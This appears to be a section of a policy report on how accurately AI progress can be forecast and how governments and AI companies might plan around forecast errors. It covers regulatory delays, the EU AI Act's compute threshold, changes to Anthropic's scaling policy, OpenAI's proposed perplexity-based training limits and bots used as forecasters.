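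In other fields, how far ahead people can make useful forecasts depends on what they are forecasting. Bauer and colleagues put the limit at one to two weeks for severe weather, about a month for large-scale weather patterns, and about a season for changes in global circulation. *Evaluation of respiratory disease hospitalisation forecasts using synthetic outbreak data* says epidemic forecasts deteriorate quickly beyond a month. Technology costs seem to stay predictable for much longer, mostly because they change more slowly.

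For anything that grows exponentially, it is better to measure how far ahead a forecast looks in doublings than in days. If epidemic cases double every ten days, a 30-day forecast covers three doublings. If AI's time horizon doubles every four months, a one-year forecast also covers three. On this view, a one-year AI forecast resembles a one-month epidemic forecast, and it isn't surprising that both go badly wrong when the growth rate changes.

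### The closest comparison

Judged by how much forecasts beat a baseline, AI is most like the technologies whose costs Farmer and Lafond studied. The Epoch Capabilities Index has risen fairly steadily within each period, and extrapolating its trend worked well once enough reasoning models had come out. The main difference is that a dollar per watt meant the same thing in 1980 and 2013, while AI benchmarks saturate and their replacements test different skills. Farmer and Lafond had a similar problem with some technologies, such as television sets, which improved greatly in quality as well as price. They expect better units would make their forecasts more accurate, and the same may be true of AI.

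At turning points, forecasting AI is more like forecasting an economy or an epidemic, since forecasters in all three fields keep their predictions too close to the recent past. But recessions and epidemic waves end, so a forecaster who ignores one will eventually be nearly right again. The pace of AI progress on the index didn't return to its old level after 2024. Economists also have 153 recessions from which to estimate how often forecasts fail, while AI has one well-documented break and perhaps the start of another, far too few to estimate how often breaks happen.

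AI differs most from weather in how much feedback forecasters get. Tournament organisers could narrow this gap by asking more short-term questions and scoring them against the same baseline every month. But AI forecasters would still have no equivalent of the laws of physics, which stay the same while meteorologists learn to use them better.

AI can be used to do AI research, and this difference could matter more than any of the others. The weather doesn't respond to forecasts, and making solar panels cheaper doesn't make them useful for solar research. An epidemic does drive its own growth, and Cramer and colleagues point out that people may change their behaviour after seeing a forecast. But an epidemic eventually runs short of people to infect. Computers are perhaps the nearest precedent, because engineers use them to design better ones. Farmer and Lafond cite evidence that computers have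 improved faster than exponentially over long periods, and they suggest that a steady exponential may be a good approximation only for 50 years or less.

If AI speeds up AI research, the approximation could fail much sooner. Imagine that AI's time horizon takes four months to double, and that each further doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. A forecaster who assumes that the doubling time will stay at four months gets these results:

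| Time ahead | Forecast doublings | Actual doublings | Forecast too low by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 3 | 3.4 | 1.3 |
| 2 years | 6 | 8.7 | 6.5 |
| 3 years | 9 | 21.9 | About 7,400 |

The third row is implausible as a prediction, because shortages of computing power or good research ideas would slow progress long before then. The first row is more realistic, and it is more worrying for a forecaster because the measurements might not clearly show that the trend had changed. After a full year the error is only a factor of 1.3, well within METR's usual margin of a factor of two.

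## Planning governance around forecast errors

A forecast that is too low by a factor of 1.3 after a year does little harm if officials can change the rules within that year. Often they can't. Suppose a rule takes 24 months to go from decision to effect, while AI's time horizon doubles every four to seven months, roughly the range METR has measured. When the rule takes effect, the horizon will be 11 times its starting length if growth is slow and 64 times if it is fast. In general:

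growth during the delay = 2^(delay ÷ doubling time)

| Delay | Doubles every 7 months | Doubles every 4 months | Fast result ÷ slow result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1.8-fold | 2.8-fold | 1.6 |
| 18 months | 5.9-fold | 23-fold | 3.8 |
| 24 months | 11-fold | 64-fold | 5.9 |
| 40 months | about 50-fold | about 1,000-fold | about 20 |

The delay in the last row is the time the European Union's AI Act took from proposal to entry into force. With a six-month delay, drafters face a much narrower range of outcomes. If they plan for slow growth and growth is fast, the rule will be about two and a half months out of date when it takes effect, compared with ten months for a 24-month delay.

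Legislators can move faster than they did on the original Act. According to Osborne Clarke's *AI Act EN Omnibus Redline*, the European Commission proposed amendments to the Act on 19 November 2025. The final text, the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), is dated 8 July 2026, less than eight months later. But those amendments were meant to simplify existing rules, and agreeing on new duties would probably take longer.

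Officials can also find out sooner what has changed. The International AI Safety Report, backed by 30 countries, began as a yearly publication in January 2025. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl explain in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* why its writers added shorter updates between editions. Between January and August 2025, the 50% time horizon grew from about 40 minutes to more than two hours, and the top score on Humanity's Last Exam rose from about 5% to 25% during the year. Governments still have to decide how to respond to what the updates report.

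A six-month review followed by a year of implementation is still an 18-month delay. Frequent review also doesn't make up for poor measurement. On the day METR published its estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, the top of the 95% interval was already twelve times the bottom, about twice the range that two years of delay creates in the table.

### Matching the response to the error

A stable bias is the easiest error to handle because officials can adjust forecasts to correct for it, but no fixed multiplier would have worked for AI benchmarks. Applying the 7.5-fold correction that MATH needed in 2022 to AI Digest's forecasts for 2025 would have produced a predicted combined gain of about 1,000 points on four tests that had fewer than 300 points left. The direction of the bias also depends on the subject, since forecasters have overestimated computing hardware and the success of novices in a laboratory.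 Officials can reasonably plan for benchmark scores somewhat above the median forecast, but they shouldn't apply the same correction to every forecast.

Planners need a safety margin to allow for noise in forecasts. Suppose forecasts of the time horizon are typically wrong by one doubling in either direction, and the errors follow a bell curve. A planner who will accept only a 5% chance of being underprepared should then prepare for a level 1.6 doublings above the forecast, or about three times as high. That means being ready for a given level roughly 7 to 12 months before its forecast date, depending on the doubling time. Forecasters have often been overconfident, so the margin should probably be wider.

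A margin added to a forecast gives little protection against a break in the trend. The trend line through GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet was 14.6 points too low for o3, almost five years of progress at that line's pace. Hardly anyone would have agreed to a five-year margin beforehand. Watching for signs that the old trend no longer holds is more practical.

For example, an agency could raise an alarm whenever a new record on the Epoch Capabilities Index falls above the trend's 90% range. If the range is well calibrated, one record in 20 will do so by chance. Reasoning models set a new record every seven or eight weeks on average up to June 2026, so the agency should expect a false alarm about every three years. Requiring two such records in a row would make false alarms much rarer but delay the alarm by another seven or eight weeks. Claude Fable 5.2 would have narrowly set off the single-record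 alarm. After a single record, a modest response makes sense, such as ordering more tests or bringing the next review forward.

Where measurement is the problem, better tests reduce the safety margin officials need. Suppose forecasters typically miss the true time horizon by 0.8 doublings, and the test used to measure it has a typical error of 0.9 doublings, as METR's did for Opus 4.6. To be 95% sure that the published figure won't exceed the level they planned for, officials would need to plan for four times the forecast. Halving the test's error would reduce that to less than three times, even if forecasting didn't improve.

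Sarma and colleagues recommend long-term public and philanthropic funding for evaluators outside the AI companies. Their suggestions include benchmarks with new questions every month, tests that a computer generates when needed, and private test sets with strict access controls. These would help with the worn-out benchmarks that make old forecasts hard to score, but each also makes it harder to compare results from year to year.

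### Planning without a date

In a paper for RAND, an American policy research organisation, Sarma and colleagues mainly advise using forecasts to build scenarios. Defence planners prepare for a crisis over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely it is, and Sarma and colleagues think governments should prepare for the early arrival of advanced AI in the same way. Language models drafted most of the paper, and the human researchers directed, checked and revised it.

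They also want forecasters to answer conditional questions. An official who is given a 20% chance of some event learns little about whether a particular policy would change that chance. Forecasts can also influence events. Moore's law, for example, became a target that chip companies planned around. A forecast of danger that leads to effective safeguards will look wrong afterwards, and ordinary scoring would penalise the forecaster.

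In their view, different policies should respond to different evidence. Security measures should follow demonstrated capabilities, which means testing models before release and assuming the shorter of the plausible timelines. Support for research and training should continue whatever the forecasts, because stopping and restarting it is expensive. Help for workers can wait until there are measurable effects on jobs or wages, but governments must build the programmes beforehand, since expanding unemployment insurance or retraining can take years.

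#### The costs of acting early and late

Sarma and colleagues set out opposing arguments about when governments should act on AI. The argument for acting early is that dangerous systems could spread without safeguards if advanced AI arrives early and nobody has prepared. If it arrives late, governments will have paid early for expertise and testing that are useful anyway. The argument for waiting is that premature rules can favour large companies over start-ups, obstruct open-source work and block defensive uses of AI. People tend to underrate these harms because nobody can count the inventions that the rules prevented.

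A simple model shows how much depends on the balance between these costs. Suppose each month of acting too late costs L, and each month of acting too early costs E. The best date to be ready is the one by which the probability that the capability has arrived reaches:

p = E ÷ (E + L)

At that date, the expected saving from waiting another month, E(1 − p), equals the expected cost, Lp. Eli Lifland's August 2026 forecast for the Automated Coder gives these dates:

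| Cost of being late compared with being early | Probability of arrival | Be ready by |
|---|---|---|
| Nine times as high | 10% | June 2027 |
| Equal | 50% | January 2030 |
| One-ninth as high | 90% | October 2070 |

Lifland has since come to expect faster AI progress, but the principle is the same. Two officials who accept every detail of one forecast can disagree by 43 years about when to act. A better forecast would narrow the gap but not remove it. The model leaves out a great deal, including irreversible disasters, for which a monthly cost makes little sense.

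Sarma and colleagues try to avoid the choice by favouring investments that would be useful on any timeline. For governments, these include technical staff, the ability to evaluate AI systems, ways to track trends and forums for international coordination. The advice is sensible, but such investments take time to produce results, and they concede that many of the preparations would come too late if the company leaders who expect human-level AI by 2029 are right.

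### What can go wrong with triggers

A trigger is an observable event or measurement, named in advance, that sets off a policy action. Triggers are attractive because nobody has to forecast when the event will happen. Sarma and colleagues suggest two that should make planners revisit any assumption of slow progress: AI completing several-week software projects on its own, and AI substantially automating more than half of AI research.

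It is already hard to say whether either has happened. Redwood Research's trials suggest that AI can do months of software work, but only at low quality and on tasks that are easy to check. Officials could disagree about whether Google DeepMind is past the halfway mark for research or nowhere near it, because AI writes most of its production code but humans still steer or contribute to most code changes.

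Sarma and colleagues therefore warn against automatic "trip wires". AI has passed professional exams and saturated benchmarks that were expected to last, without any single milestone changing policy dramatically. They want triggers to prompt a reassessment rather than a response fixed in advance. This avoids an automatic reaction to a bad measurement, but it also lets officials do nothing when a trigger is met.

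#### Noise and late detection

Suppose a law requires stronger security once an AI's time horizon reaches 40 hours, and the test is as imprecise as METR's was for Opus 4.6. An AI with a true time horizon of 40 hours would have a 50% chance of scoring above the threshold. To detect such an AI 95% of the time, the regulator would have to act on a score of about 14 hours. On average, the rule would then take effect six to ten months before AI's true time horizon reached 40 hours, and companies could reasonably complain.

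Regulators may also learn late that a trend has changed. In November 2026, OpenAI published figures on how well 13 of its models, going back to GPT-3.5, predict text they haven't seen. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the data and found that the measure had been improving about seven times as fast since February as before. Outsiders learned of the change nine months after it began, and only because OpenAI chose to publish. Anything that doubles every four months grows almost fivefold in that time. Even OpenAI's staff would have needed results from a few models to be confident that the trend had changed.

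### The AI Act's computing threshold

A regulator can avoid some of these problems by measuring what goes into a model instead of what it can do. Under Article 51 of the AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). The model is then classified as posing systemic risk, and its developer has extra duties. Reuters' *AI models with systemic risks given pointers on how to comply* (2025) reported that these duties would apply from August 2025 and that companies would have a year to comply.

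Developers can calculate training computation before a model is finished, so the rule doesn't depend on a capability test. But it does depend on a forecast that computation will remain a good guide to capability. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) argued that many countries' AI rules relied on this assumption just as companies were turning to other methods, such as letting models reason for longer before they answer. Bengio and colleagues later reported that the large gains of 2025 had come mostly without bigger training runs.

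Such a threshold becomes outdated as methods improve and budgets grow. In a hypothetical case, if better methods halve the computation needed for a given capability each year, then after three years a developer can match a model that once needed 10²⁵ operations with about 1.25 × 10²⁴. The new model falls below the threshold, although it is just as capable. Meanwhile, companies with growing budgets train many models that exceed the threshold but are no longer exceptional.

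The Act has ways to deal with both problems. The Commission can change the threshold and add other indicators through delegated acts, which let it adjust technical details without a new law. Under Article 51, it can also designate a model below the threshold, either on its own initiative or after a warning from a scientific panel.

These powers only help if the Commission uses them. In April, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that the threshold still reflected the technology of 2023 and that tens of models would probably pass it within months. Experts and EU governments had asked for an update, but the Commission hadn't committed to one. Companies want rules they can plan around, which is a reason not to change the threshold often. But the Commission already had the evidence and the legal power to update it, so better forecasts alone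 wouldn't have solved the problem.

### Company safety frameworks

AI companies' own policies rely more directly on capability. In September 2023, Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which listed dangerous capabilities and the protections each would require. The company would pause if it couldn't put them in place in time. Williams and Freund report in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that 11 other companies have since adopted similar frameworks, and that these influenced laws in California, New York and the European Union.

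The first year showed how hard it is to build in a safety margin. The policy called for a buffer so that a model wouldn't reach a dangerous threshold before the next tests, even if Anthropic scaled it up sixfold. In October 2024, Anthropic admitted that its tests in one area hadn't been designed to establish this buffer, and that it couldn't confidently predict one with its methods. It had also finished a round of tests three days late. Anthropic then extended the interval between tests from three months to six, to avoid rushed work. If capability doubles every four to seven months, it could grow 1.8-fold to 2.8-fold in six months, compared with 1.3-fold to 1.7-fold in three.

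By February 2026, Anthropic was struggling to tell whether a model had crossed a threshold. It decided that Claude Opus 4.6 couldn't fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher, but said that ruling this out was getting harder and required more subjective judgement than it liked. Two weeks later, it replaced the whole policy with one that dropped that threshold and the commitment to pause but kept the existing protections.

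Anthropic gave two main reasons for removing the commitment. A company that paused alone might fall behind less careful rivals, and because reaching a threshold had very burdensome consequences, Anthropic had an incentive not to declare that it had reached one. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, adds in *responsible scaling policy v3* that some of the old requirements were distorting the company's safety work. Critics can reply that a commitment is supposed to be burdensome, and that Anthropic removed this one when it was becoming relevant.

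Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came to see it more favourably. They had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and they prefer an honest policy to a promise the company wouldn't keep. They also value the new Risk Reports, which Anthropic promises every three to six months and which cover some unreleased models. But Anthropic still sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact. The first version of the new policy required outside review only in narrow circumstances.

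The new threshold for AI research is a model that can achieve in one year what would take two years at the 2018 to 2024 pace of AI progress. In April, Anthropic clarified that this means progress in AI capabilities, not researchers' productivity. METR estimated in November that Anthropic was advancing about twice as fast as in 2024 and 2025, which seems very close to the threshold. Whether that pace crosses it depends on how fast AI improved before 2024, how much of the speed-up AI itself caused, and evidence Anthropic has redacted.

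Companies can usually revise their policies faster than legislatures can revise laws. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, was the fifth version in less than five months. But a company can loosen its rules as quickly as it can tighten them, so quick revision protects the public only if someone outside the company has a say in the changes.

### Limits based on perplexity

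OpenAI's November proposal would tie limits to a measure between computation and tested capability. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, suggests that companies compare their models by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen. For each token, meaning a word or part of a word, the model gives a probability to whatever actually comes next. Then:

log-perplexity = −(average of ln(probability given to the actual next token))

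Log-perplexity is the log score from forecasting tournaments with the sign reversed, so lower is better. A model that gives every correct token a probability of 50% has a log-perplexity of 0.69.

*OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes the central passage of the proposal. In the passage, Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, expects models to gain further transformative abilities when log-perplexity is between about 0.68 and 0.70, but doesn't know what those abilities will be. He wants developers to agree on a first limit and not cross it until people can better understand and monitor AI's behaviour.

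The speed of progress makes it difficult to plan around forecast errors. According to Cotra and colleagues, OpenAI's log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards. A fall from 0.70 to 0.68 would have taken 11 months at the old pace but takes about seven weeks at the new one. If companies discovered a dangerous new ability at 0.70, they would have very little time to agree on a response.

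In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman supported limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) describes the two principles behind these limits: they can loosen as safety methods improve and people's own abilities grow, and a company must show adequate safeguards before it passes each one. Altman and Brockman didn't specify the first limit, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

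#### Objections and replies

Perplexity has an advantage over the AI Act's measure because it reflects gains from using computation more efficiently, which a limit on computation would miss. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a comment from someone at METR that much of the recent acceleration seems to come from such gains.

Comparing perplexity between companies' models is harder. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models divide text into more tokens than OpenAI's do, which lowers their perplexity per token. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total log-perplexity of 70. If one divides the passage into 100 tokens and the other into 130, their averages per token are 0.70 and 0.54. Dividing by the number of characters instead would remove this difference. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing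 proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) suggests that a third party could fairly easily create a shared set of texts for the test.

They worry more about cheating. A model that gives zero probability to the letter Z has infinite perplexity on any text that contains one, yet it could still be extremely capable. Auditors would notice such a crude trick, but a company might find subtler ones, so auditors would need to read the training code and data. They might also have to retrain a model briefly to reveal abilities the company had hidden.

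*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) gives Anthropic's own figures in response. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, considers perplexity an excellent research tool but objects to using it alone as a limit. Companies measure it after pretraining, the first stage of training, so it leaves out everything a model later learns from reinforcement learning.

In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) notes that GPT-4o and o3 had about the same pretraining result but capability scores of 127 and 149. These appear to be Epoch Capabilities Index scores, in which case the difference equals about a year and a half of progress at the reasoning models' pace. A perplexity limit would therefore have missed most of the largest known break in the trend. Lorica also reports Anthropic's concern that a limit would push companies towards more reinforcement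 learning, which has its own safety problems.

Companies could also keep inventing better training methods while the limit held. If they later lifted it, or one of them broke it, capability could jump almost to where it would have been without the limit. Larsen and colleagues call this an overhang and would also limit research on training methods. They still support the proposal, provided a reasonable third party enforces it, because they think even a temporary delay would be useful and companies could improve the standard over time.

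### Precaution, patience and resilience

The argument for precaution draws on the many forecasts that underestimated AI progress, such as those for MATH, the Mathematical Olympiad and the problems AI solved in 2026. Officials who waited for the median date would have been late in all these cases. Larsen and colleagues go further, saying AI companies should slow down now because control methods, security and society's preparations are already inadequate. That conclusion depends more on judging today's safeguards than on forecasting the next breakthrough.

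But forecasters have also overestimated AI's effects. Before the trial in which novices attempted laboratory work with AI's help, forecasters expected 27% of them to finish, and 5.2% did. Strict controls justified by that forecast would have been based on a figure about five times the actual rate. The precautionary argument is therefore stronger for forecasts of test scores than for forecasts of real-world harm.

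People who would rather wait for evidence can use the same record to argue that governments shouldn't impose definite costs to prevent speculative harms when forecasts are this unreliable. This argument is persuasive when harm builds up slowly and can be undone. It is much weaker when governments need two years to respond to evidence with a rule, because AI could be 11 to 64 times as capable by then. The evidence may also be inconclusive. Bengio and colleagues describe how three companies added protections to models in 2025 because they could neither show nor rule out that the models were dangerous.

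In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will probably spread through society gradually, as earlier technologies did, and that governments should favour resilience, which means strengthening society's ability to withstand and recover from harm. In cybersecurity, for example, defenders would find and fix weaknesses faster, regardless of who might exploit them. Sarma and colleagues cite Narayanan and Kapoor for the point that a new ability may not help attackers much if practical obstacles remain. The result of the laboratory trial is consistent with this.

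Resilience depends least on predicting when advanced AI will arrive. Better hospitals and more secure software are useful whether it arrives in 2027 or 2050. But defences also take years to build, and some harms could be too sudden or severe for recovery to be adequate. The cost model suggests that governments should start early on measures that are cheap or useful anyway, including the legal powers and independent tests required for triggers. On the same reasoning, they should demand stronger evidence for measures that are expensive and hard to reverse, though people who expect catastrophe will still find this approach too slow.

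### AI systems as forecasters

AI may be able to supply some of the frequent forecasts this kind of planning needs. In the first months of 2026, Metaculus compared the combined forecasts of leading bots with the combined forecasts of ten professional forecasters on 99 questions about many subjects. The bots scored 1.25 points worse on average, with a 95% interval from 4.87 worse to 2.37 better, so the difference could easily be due to chance. In the second quarter of 2025, the bots had been 20 points behind.

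Nine of the ten professionals still beat every bot individually. Adding bots to the team stopped helping after about ten, and large teams did worse, so a government couldn't get an excellent forecast just by averaging hundreds of mediocre ones.

Bots could answer the same questions every week and estimate how the answers would change under different policies, which would be expensive with professional forecasters. But the tournament's questions resolved within about five months, and good results on car deliveries or company listings don't show that bots can foresee a break from the trend in AI progress. The standard instructions for Metaculus's own bots include a reminder that good forecasters give extra weight to the status quo because the world usually changes slowly. That is good advice for most questions, but it would have made forecasts worse in 2022 and 2024.
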